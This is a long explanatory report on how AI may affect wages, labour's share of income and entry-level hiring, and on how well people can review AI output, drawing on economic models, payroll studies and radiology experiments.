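He then divides work into bottleneck work, such as energy, food, logistics, science and decision making, and supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and academic economics. Output can grow indefinitely only if bottleneck work grows too or becomes infinitely valuable. As output keeps growing, supplementary work can stay fixed without becoming ever more expensive. He calls the examples illustrative, since people in the future may want different things.

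AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. Suppose that only people maintained power stations and AI did everything else. As compute grew, the rest of the economy would expand but maintenance would not, so an extra hour of maintenance would become more and more valuable. Eventually it would be worth more than the compute needed to replace it, and firms would switch some compute to maintenance. The value of an extra hour of supplementary work has a limit, so firms may never have reason to switch compute to it.

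Restrepo also uses this point to answer the argument that comparative advantage would reserve some essential work for people. In Ricardo's example, only one of the two trading partners has to specialize. If the other is big enough, as AI is in an economy with abundant compute, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative price.

If all work is bottleneck work, total output eventually becomes:

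Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is all the machine compute, H is the compute needed to replace everyone who works, and A is the output of one unit of compute. The contributions of people and machines add up, whereas in the O-ring model they multiply. A worker is worth the compute she saves, and her wage can't exceed the cost of that compute. People who do supplementary work earn less than this limit, because firms would automate their work too if their pay reached it.

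### Labour's share of income

In the long run, labour's share of income is at most H / (Q + H), where Q is machine compute and H is the compute equivalent of human labour. To gauge H, Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the lower figure, eight billion people perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second. If machine compute reached that amount, labour's share would be at most half, and at a hundred times that amount, at most about 1 percent.

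| Machine compute (operations a second) | Maximum labour share at 10¹⁶ per brain | Maximum labour share at 10¹⁸ per brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (the paper's figure for today) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 50% | 99% |
| 8 × 10²⁷ | 1% | 50% |
| 8 × 10²⁹ | 0.01% | 1% |

Machine compute, at 10²¹, is 80,000 times smaller than even the low estimate for human brains. The limit on labour's share is therefore far above the actual share of about 60 percent and has no effect yet. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated in November 2026 that AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, machine compute would take about 12 years to grow from 10²¹ to 8 × 10²⁵, and five more to grow another hundredfold.

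*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 10¹⁸ as the total for all human brains combined, but that is the high estimate for a single brain. If 10¹⁸ were the total, today's computers would already limit labour's share to about 0.1 percent.

The number of operations in a brain is also a poor guide to the compute needed to replace a worker. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that a computer does a sum in one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Counting AI agents instead gives a very different result. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that up to nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. If each could replace one person, labour's share would be at most about 80 percent. Agents on cheap models can't yet do that, but the calculation shows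 how much depends on α.

Total wages can rise even when labour's share of income falls, if income grows enough. If output grows from 100 to 10,000 while labour's share falls from 60 to 1 percent, total wages rise from 60 to 100. Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to. This argument applies only to total wages, so some workers could still earn less. It also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If land and energy were scarce too, people in the zone would have to compete with AI companies for them.

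### How fast the ceiling can fall

Suppose the compute needed to replace an hour of someone's work costs $40. If that cost falls 13-fold in a year, the ceiling on their hourly wage falls to about $3.

The 13-fold figure comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an Epoch AI article by Roodman and Bye (2026). They measured the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

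Unlike a benchmark question, an hour of paid work may take AI several attempts, and someone may have to check the result. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that AI prices adjusted for quality fell by about half in a year, but the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Companies charge for AI by the token, a small chunk of text, and newer models that reason at length use so many more tokens that the saving disappears.

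| Measure of cost | Fall in a year | Ceiling after a year, from $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark score, when first reached (Roodman and Bye) | 75-fold | $0.53 |
| Fixed benchmark score, average | 13-fold | $3.08 |
| Fixed benchmark score, two years later | 4.7-fold | $8.51 |
| Price adjusted for quality (Zhu) | about 2-fold | $19 |
| Price of a completed task | none | $40 |

The last row is closest to what an employer pays, but it covers a short period while buyers were moving to more capable models. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors' money may also be keeping prices below cost.

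A falling dollar ceiling on the worker's wage does not necessarily make her poorer, because AI may also lower the prices of what she buys. In Restrepo's model, if the compute needed for every kind of work fell 13-fold, the ceiling on her real wage would not change, because each unit of compute would produce 13 times as much. That ceiling falls if the compute needed for her work drops faster than the compute needed for everything else.

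Restrepo's long-run result assumes that the compute needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling. Until it does, one worker's wage ceiling can keep dropping relative to another's. How suddenly wages reach the ceiling depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate a worker's tasks one at a time, starting with those that need the least compute, and she gradually moves to the remaining tasks. If the limit is algorithms, her pay can rise while one essential task can't be automated, then drop suddenly when a new system can do it.

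Lichtenberg thinks 2026 looks more like the second case, and cites data center construction workers, who earn about 32 percent more than those on other sites. But Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips exceeds supply, which fits the first case. The two cases may apply to different occupations.

### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh simulate what happens to wages on the way to full automation. They break jobs into basic tasks and rank the tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more of these tasks. Automation then pushes people into fewer tasks, which lowers their wages. But it also encourages investment in machines, which makes labour scarce relative to capital and pushes wages back up.

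| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

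The two AGI scenarios have AGI arriving in 5 and 20 years, the range Hinton gave in May 2023. With the paper's settings, the wage starts at about 1.40 and ends at 0.50 in both scenarios, a fall of almost two-thirds. The size of the fall depends on the assumption that one worker and one unit of capital do equal amounts of any task that machines can do.

This seems to contradict Restrepo's finding that workers as a group gain because the two analyses have different starting points. Restrepo compares full automation with a world that has no compute, while Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines already do about 61 percent of tasks and people earn high wages for doing the rest. With no machines at all, the workers in Korinek and Suh's model would also earn 0.50. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise the same objection in general terms in *Discussion*, a published response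 to Restrepo. They doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation, which is the change people actually face.

Korinek and Suh also weaken the argument that new tasks will always protect workers from automation. Their example is prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI, which was a new job but consists of old basic tasks, such as deciding what result one wants, reading the output and judging whether to try again. If machines can do all the basic tasks, they can do any new job built from them.

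People could stay ahead of automation forever if there were always harder tasks to move on to, as in the first scenario. But a human brain has finite computing power, which suggests that there is a hardest task. Even if tasks never run out, wages may stop rising. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years. Automated science would help workers because better technology makes an hour of labour produce more, so wages can rise even while labour's share of income falls toward zero.

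*Data-Driven Automation* models an economy in which work generates the data that trains AI to do it. If tasks are complements, the paper predicts that wages will rise at first and then stagnate, because the economy needs every task and AI gradually learns them all. If tasks can easily replace one another, AI concentrates on a few, and wages can keep growing. Complementarity therefore hurts workers in the long run in this model, although it protects them in the O-ring model.

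### Whether compute keeps growing

Thompson and colleagues question the assumption that compute will keep expanding. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. Without better chips or algorithms, more compute costs proportionally more money. Recent growth has relied heavily on spending. Anthropic's spending is rising about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, and no company can sustain that for long.

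Thompson and colleagues also cite research that found people would remain cheaper for decades at tasks computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The cost of AI in general may fall faster than that. A cost that halves every year takes ten years to fall a thousandfold, compared with less than three years for one that falls 13-fold annually. But the cost of a vision system also includes collecting data and fitting the system to each workplace, and there is no reason to expect those costs to fall as fast as the price of answering test questions.

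### Work that people want a person to do

Machines can't replace people in some work at any price, because customers are paying for a person to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement spectators want to see. People also still watch humans play chess, long after engines became stronger than any human player.

Restrepo expects the preference for human providers to matter less than people think. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. Enough compute might well make up for the missing human touch in therapy, because patients want to get better, but the argument is much less convincing for sport.

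If enough customers insist on having a person do the work, Restrepo's ceiling no longer applies. Suppose people always spend a tenth of their income on work that only a person can do, and all of that money goes to the workers. Labour's share of income then never falls below 10 percent, however much compute there is. The price of this work rises as the economy grows. The work would be a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition, but compute could never remove it.

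Nobody knows how large this demand would be. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that people spend more of their income on health care, entertainment and education as they get richer. But patients and students may care mostly about results and might choose AI if it gave better ones. Audiences also concentrate on a few stars, so total demand could be large without supporting many people.

Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs," such as priest and judge, which society might choose to keep human. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation became possible. But they expect the choice to become harder to defend if machines prove to be much fairer judges. Keeping jobs human could also reduce output. When they slow automation in their baseline AGI scenario to make wages grow as fast as possible, the economy loses little output at first but eventually gives up almost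 all the output it could have had.

### The reverse of moving up

In Restrepo's model, the only work left entirely to people may be work that growth doesn't depend on, which is the opposite of what the move-up argument predicts. He lists decision making, science and running infrastructure as possible bottlenecks to growth, so AI would do this work, perhaps alongside some people. Waiters, potters and designers could keep their jobs because the economy can grow without more of what they produce.

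In the model, workers who change tasks move to whichever of their tasks takes the most compute to automate, which is not necessarily a higher-level one. Korinek and Suh note that walking on uneven ground takes a lot of computation, although it feels effortless. A nurse's last well-paid task might be lifting patients, while AI diagnoses them and plans their treatment.

Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed." Most income would go to the owners of compute, so living standards would depend much more on who owned the compute than on anyone's job. He suggests paying a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners' wealth could also give them overwhelming political power, in which case workers might not even receive the value of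 the compute their work saves.

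## Entry-level work and the route to senior jobs

Until AI can do every task, people will still have some higher-level work. The argument that automation moves people up also assumes that they can reach this work and that there is enough of it for them.

Suppose ten clerks at an insurance company each decide 20 claims a day. The company buys AI that drafts the decisions, and one reviewer can now check all 200. If a supervisor who already checks the clerks' decisions takes that job, no clerk moves up. If a clerk takes it, the other nine can all move up only if claims rise to 2,000 a day or the company has other senior work for them. If claims double, the company needs two reviewers, and eight clerks are left over. At 7 percent growth a year, claims would take about 34 years to reach 2,000 a day.

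Cash machines left a much smaller job loss to offset. Opening about 50% more urban branches would have preserved every teller job, and banks opened nearly that many.

The insurance company can cut nine jobs without firing anyone if it doesn't replace clerks who leave. In that case, the people who lose most are those who would have applied for the jobs.

### Fewer young people hired

This seems to be happening in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs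 is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Total employment also grew, by 4 percent in the most exposed group and 6 percent overall.

The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, as have young workers in other jobs. Some young people have gone into less exposed occupations instead, but not quite enough to make up the difference, and total employment in the age group fell by 1.9 percent.

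Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them from those where they mostly use it as an aid. Young people's employment fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This supports the claim that AI can make senior work more valuable, but the people who benefited were mostly senior already.

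In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Fewer people also left their jobs, as in the United States. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall in hiring at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts it at 28 percent for junior hires in office jobs. Neither figure is an estimate of how many jobs AI has eliminated.

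### Danish firms that use chatbots

The best evidence that AI is not to blame comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and office clerks. In late 2024, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded, and the researchers linked their answers to official records of pay, hours and occupation.

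They then compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, chatbot use had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. Employment of young people in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't.

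The Danish survey also gives some support to the move-up argument. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Some of these tasks, such as checking AI's output, are higher-level work. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often to IT support or clerical work, which don't require formal credentials. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. But they were too few to affect the average, and people often change jobs because someone has offered them more money, so chatbots may not have caused the faster growth.

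### Why the studies disagree

Some economists blame the fall in youth hiring on rising interest rates, which made it more expensive for firms to expand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and several other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed group. (It uses firms with records back to 2018.)

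| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| How much people work from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. Education explains about half, and the estimate for the remaining half is too uncertain to distinguish clearly from zero. Graduates might be having trouble finding work for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI might also be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case holding education constant removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second explanation.

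Another explanation is that firms, especially in technology, hired too many people during the pandemic and are now correcting for it. Exposed occupations came through the pandemic better than others, but that advantage had roughly disappeared by November 2022, so the later decline took young workers in these jobs below where they had been before. The gap also remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

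The American and Danish results disagree most sharply, partly because the studies define exposure differently. The American study compares occupations, while the Danish one compares workplaces within exposed occupations. If AI were replacing juniors only at firms that used it, the Danish comparison should have shown this. The French economists also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms, although a change among young workers might not show up in total employment.

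A firm can cut junior hiring without using chatbots much itself, because it expects AI to do the work soon or because it is losing customers to firms that already use AI. Comparing users with non-users would miss both effects. Use is also hard to measure. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, did find fewer people entering junior roles. They identified firms that used AI by looking for AI skills in job advertisements, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this method reliably shows who uses a chatbot.

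The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much by themselves. They are good evidence that chatbots had not displaced Danish workers in the first two years, but can't rule out an effect since then.

The American figures may also be too high because large firms and exposed jobs make up a larger share of ADP's data than of the economy as a whole. The gap is smaller in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the estimates have become more sensitive to how they account for changes in each firm's overall hiring. They describe the results as patterns, not as proof that AI caused them. On balance, AI has probably reduced junior hiring in the jobs it can most easily automate, but by less than 19 percent.

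### Where call-centre workers go

Employment figures don't show whether people who leave a shrinking occupation move up. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) tracks call-centre workers into their next jobs. The number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It had risen every quarter since 2009, but in each of the past eight quarters it has been lower than a year earlier.

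In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, better-paid office work is still growing, but few call-centre workers reach it. Only 10.8 percent of those who move go into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get the most from a product), or software and data. Median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent in those moves. Half of those who move go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

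These figures include people who left by choice, and without the same figures from before ChatGPT, it is hard to know whether moving up has become more difficult. But they show that growth in higher-level work nearby is not enough to move people into it. A call-centre worker may live in the same city as a growing software company and still lack the skills to work there.

AI could also bring work to poorer countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that by making language easier to trade, AI also makes it easier to trade labour across borders. Call centres in India or the Philippines could then win work from richer countries, even as each call takes less staff time. These jobs have been the way into formal office work for many women and young people there.

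### Junior tasks as training

The insurance company's reviewer can spot a bad decision because she spent years deciding claims. If nobody does that work any more, the company will have to find another way to train her successor.

Early jobs seem to have lasting effects. Ide cites research on economists who got better first jobs because they happened to graduate in a good year. They published more throughout their careers. Other research found that people who leave college in a recession earn less for years.

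Ide also cites studies of surgery, where trainees used to learn by taking part in operations. With a robotic system, the senior surgeon can do more of the operation alone, so trainees get less practice. A chief of surgery said of new surgeons who could not do the work, "They haven't had any experience doing it."

A shortage of seniors is less certain than these examples suggest, because many organizations have far more juniors than they will ever promote. If the insurance company had ten clerks at a time, each staying five years, and one senior reviewer who stayed twenty, forty clerks would pass through for each senior vacancy. With one clerk at a time, there would still be four candidates. The problem is more serious in professions such as medicine, where most trainees are expected to become seniors, and for firms that train nobody because they hope to hire people their competitors have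 trained.

### Ide's model of lost know-how

Ide uses a model to explain why firms might train too few people even when training more would make everyone better off. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert needs a set of routine tasks done and can give each one to a novice or a machine. Novices who do the tasks pick up tacit knowledge from the experts they work for.

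The number of tasks an expert gives to novices is:

L = (ρ − w) / c

Here ρ is the cost of having a machine do a task, w is the novice's wage for it, and c measures how quickly supervision becomes more expensive as novices take on more tasks. If ρ is 10, w is 4 and c is 1, the expert gives novices 6 tasks. If machines become cheaper and ρ falls to 5, the expert gives novices only 1.

Novices would accept lower wages in exchange for learning, as unpaid interns do. But they start with no money, so they can't pay the expert to take them on, and a bank can't accept future know-how as collateral for a loan. Even if novices worked for free, supervising them would have a cost, so they would get at most 5 tasks. The expert also gains nothing when a well-trained novice later teaches others. For both reasons, firms automate more junior work than is good for the economy.

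Each generation's stock of know-how depends on how much contact its novices had with experts:

next stock = (L + ν)^θ × current stock

The term ν stands for the ideas novices have by themselves, and θ, which Ide sets to 0.5, stands for how much experts differ in skill. If ν is 0, know-how doubles in a generation when L is 4, stays the same when L is 1, and shrinks when L is below 1. The economy can therefore settle into fast growth, slow growth or stagnation, depending on how cheap machines are and how much people know at the start.

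To get a sense of scale, Ide assumes that 65 percent of economic growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge and that each career stage lasts 20 years. If AI automates a fraction a of entry-level tasks, annual growth then falls, in percentage points, by:

102 × [1 − (1 − 0.4225a)^0.025]

| | 5% of entry-level tasks automated | 30% automated |
|---|---|---|
| One-time gain from using AI | 0.71% | 7% |
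| Fall in annual growth | 0.05 points | 0.35 points |
| Time until the gain is gone | under 15 years | under 20 years |
| Output in 2100, compared with no AI | 2.7% lower | 14.2% lower |

Ide calls this an illustration, not a forecast. It leaves out any help AI gives to innovation, which could easily outweigh losses of this size. If firms create new junior roles after twenty years, growth recovers, but the lost know-how is still enough to cancel the one-time gain. The model also assumes that experts' knowledge stays valuable. If AI did the experts' work too, the economy would lose less by failing to train new experts, but novices would have no higher-level work to move into.

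### When automation climbs the ladder

In Ide's model, machines do only junior tasks. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) models whole careers, using LinkedIn résumés to estimate how much each job prepares people for others. A programmer, for example, may be learning to become a software manager.

In Gaur's model, automating one occupation can lead firms to automate more of the occupations above it. This is probably because when fewer people work as programmers, fewer are ready to become managers. Experienced managers then become scarcer and more expensive, which gives firms more reason to hand some of their work to AI. If so, automating lower-level work can shrink the share of higher-level work that people do. Comparing AI with today's managers would not reveal this weakness in the move-up argument.

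Gaur also finds a reason for optimism, which is that young people can see which careers are closing and start in different ones. In the long run, this spreads the gains from automation more evenly across workers with different skills. It helps people still choosing a career much more than it helps a programmer ten years into one.

*Automation, Learning and Career Dynamics* describes a model economy with two possible long-run outcomes. If people learn a lot on the job, cheaper technology increases learning and makes people better off. If they learn little, cheaper technology pushes the economy into a trap with too few skilled people. The best policy in the model is to tax automation profits and subsidize spending that keeps creating new tasks for people to manage.

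### The economic adviser's first job

Furman, who thinks AI could replace most of the staff of the Council of Economic Advisers, has held both junior and senior posts there. As a junior staffer under President Clinton, Furman tracked data, drafted reports and worked on speeches for Joseph Stiglitz and Janet Yellen. Furman believes that AI, directed by senior people, could now do 95 percent of that job. The other 5 percent was travelling with Stiglitz and running errands for him, such as finding a new tie after a spill.

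Furman doesn't think AI could have replaced him when he later chaired the council. The chair briefs the president, testifies to Congress and spends much of the day in meetings. He thinks the chair's safety from replacement has nothing to do with being smarter or more senior. In his view, junior staff at the National Economic Council, a neighbouring White House office that runs meetings and builds coalitions, are probably safer from AI than some economists at his old council who have decades of experience.

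But Furman also says he would not be the person he is today without that first job and the mentoring that came with it. About ten of the council's staff were juniors, many of them on the way to a doctorate. A council that had AI do their work would save money immediately, but the loss might not show until the country needed its next generation of advisers. Furman's comparison suggests one way to avoid this, which is to start young economists in the offices where the work is dealing with people. They would learn to run a meeting there, but perhaps not to tell when an analysis is wrong.

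Radiology has the same difficulty, although hospitals still want more radiologists. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, distinguishes losing a skill from "never-skilling," or failing to develop it. An experienced radiologist has seen thousands of normal scans and can sense when the AI has marked something harmless. A trainee who has always had the AI's answer on the screen may look for reasons to agree with it.

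### Replacing what the job used to teach

If the problem is only that AI has taken the practice tasks, people could practise in other ways. Wu suggests that trainees interpret each scan before they see the AI's interpretation. AI could also look through thousands of a trainee's past cases for patterns in the mistakes, which no supervisor has time to do, and create simulated cases that target them. Pilots have long practised emergencies in simulation, and a trainee could likewise see more rare diseases in a year than a hospital would in ten.

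Simulation works best where someone knows the right answer. A trainee can compare her reading of an old scan with what the surgeon found. But a junior economist can't replay a decision about Medicare to see whether different advice would have turned out better, and much of what Furman learned from Stiglitz and Yellen was probably about decisions like this.

AI can also make up for some missing experience. According to Ide, an AI assistant for customer support mostly helped less skilled staff, raising their productivity by 30 percent. Ide also cites an experiment in which people wrote two texts in succession. Without AI, the quality of the first text was a fair guide to the quality of the second, with a correlation of 0.41. With AI, the correlation fell to 0.14 because the tool narrowed the gap between good and bad writers.

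Those results measure how well people do with AI's help, not how much they have learned. A clerk who decides claims well because the AI tells her what to look for may be no better at catching the AI's mistakes. In Ide's model, such assistants help experts who learned too little as novices, but they also give novices less reason to learn. Wu reports no results for the training methods and says researchers still need to find out whether learning with AI makes trainees more accurate or less independent.

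Firms could also pay people to learn. Kinder (2026), in *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model*, takes the idea from medicine, where new doctors spend years working under supervision. The obstacle is cost. Suppose a junior clerk costs $50,000 a year and does work worth $45,000. Training her costs the company $5,000 a year, plus her supervisor's time. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, employing her costs $45,000 a year more than using AI, and a competitor can hire her once she is trained. Ide therefore suggests that governments subsidize mentoring or tax the automation of entry-level work.

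Whoever pays for the training also has to guess what AI will be able to do by the end of it. A five-year programme that starts now will produce its first reviewers at the end of 2031. Those reviewers will be worth the money only if they can still find mistakes that AI can't.

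## Can a person check a system that is better at the task

Reviewers fix some of a machine's mistakes, but they also spoil some of its correct answers. A post-editor may correct a name that the software got wrong and then replace a good phrase with a worse one. As the machine improves, it leaves fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers to spoil. A reviewer who used to improve the work can therefore start to make it worse, even with the same skill as before.

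### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system is right with probability a. The reviewer fixes a share c of its errors and spoils a share v of its correct answers. Accuracy after the review is:

a(1 − v) + (1 − a)c

The review raises accuracy only if the reviewer fixes more answers than she spoils:

(1 − a)c > av

The table follows one reviewer as the system gets better. She fixes 40 percent of its errors (c = 0.40) and changes 5 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones (v = 0.05). The last column shows how large v could be before her review lowered accuracy.

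| System alone | After her review | Largest harmless v |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 10% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 4.4% |
| 95% | about 92% | 2.1% |
| 99% | about 94% | 0.4% |

Her checking improves the results until the system is right about 89 percent of the time. If the system were right 99 percent of the time, she would help only if she changed fewer than one in 250 of its correct answers to wrong ones.

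The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. In every 1,000 answers from the system that is 95 percent accurate, she fixes 20 errors and spoils about 48 correct answers. That could easily be a good trade if the errors she fixes are missed tumours and the ones she introduces are unnecessary follow-up scans. Her checking is worthwhile whenever fixing an error matters at least 2.4 times as much as spoiling a correct answer.

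In practice, c and v also change with the system. A better system's remaining errors are usually harder to see, so c tends to fall. An employer can measure c by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewer finds, as Margondai and colleagues recommend. The employer could measure v by planting answers known to be correct.

### Teams and their stronger member

Most research on human-machine teams doesn't report c and v separately, but it does show whether the team beat the machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

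When people were better than the AI, the human-AI team outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so most of these experiments tested how well people review an AI's work.

Two tasks from a single set of experiments show the difference. The AI was right 73 percent of the time in both.

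| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The formula implies that people replaced at least 5 percent of the AI's correct answers about hotel reviews with wrong ones, and more if they also fixed any of its errors. In the bird task, they must have fixed at least 63 percent of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, which would explain both results.

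These experiments mostly used older AI that sorted things into categories. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but they again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35.

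The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons because most experiments never measured the AI alone. The method is also slightly unfair to teams, because they have to beat the higher of the two partners' scores, which luck may have raised a little. Even so, the two analyses agree closely, considering how different the technologies they studied were.

Both also suggest that review is a poor way to combine people and AI. In the update, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only 3 of the 106 earlier experiments had assigned the parts in advance. The researchers warn that experiments that divide the task may differ from the rest in other ways, so the division may not be what helped.

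Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that scoring AI systems alone on benchmarks rewards developers for building replacements for people. They want benchmarks to score human-machine teams instead. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI system more accurate could make the team worse, because people found its mistakes harder to predict. They also cite a study of creative work by Chen and Chan, in which non-experts did better when AI commented on what they had written. Experts in the study did worse when AI wrote the draft, because the draft anchored their thinking.

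Better tests would probably lead to AI that is easier to work with, which would raise c and lower v. But for any given c and v, a review helps less as the system gets more accurate.

### Radiologists who see the AI's prediction

The most detailed evidence on why review goes wrong comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw the patient's medical history, an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, or both.

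The AI, which dates from 2019, was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their own estimates moved 18 percent closer to the AI's. This shift improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent but reduced it when the AI was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes behind this. Radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight, and they treated those estimates as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a disease, and a certain shadow on the X-ray triples the odds of it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance at 25 percent. If the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow and she counts it as separate evidence, she triples the odds again and arrives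 at 50 percent.

The medical history, which the AI didn't have, improved the radiologists' accuracy by about 4 percent. This is the best reason to keep a person involved, but it no longer applies once someone gives the AI the history too. Even a perfect combination of both opinions would have been only slightly more accurate than the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer.

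Accuracy was measured against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. That is reasonable for AI at this level, but as AI improves, it becomes harder to find people who can assess it. A system that was better than all five radiologists would be marked wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

Newer software has not clearly changed the result. In a 2026 study, Lemke and colleagues tested four commercial tools on chest X-rays from 1,200 patients. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, five radiologists read the X-rays once alone and once with each tool, with two weeks between sessions. None of the tools consistently made them more accurate, and some radiologists did worse with some tools because they reported fluid or nodules that weren't there.

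Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds a case, and four felt more confident. With some tools, they also asked senior colleagues for help less often. That saves time, but it also removes a second check from cases where the AI may have misled the first reader. All five had at most six years' experience, so more senior radiologists might have rejected more of the false alarms.

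### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when there is reason to doubt it. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestions were correct, but only 20 to 45 percent when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

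The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment gave the AI too little weight, which is closer to the opposite of automation bias. In the formula, automation bias lowers c because the reviewer lets errors through, while too little trust raises v because she overrules correct answers. Reviewers who are told to be more sceptical may therefore fix more errors and still lower accuracy.

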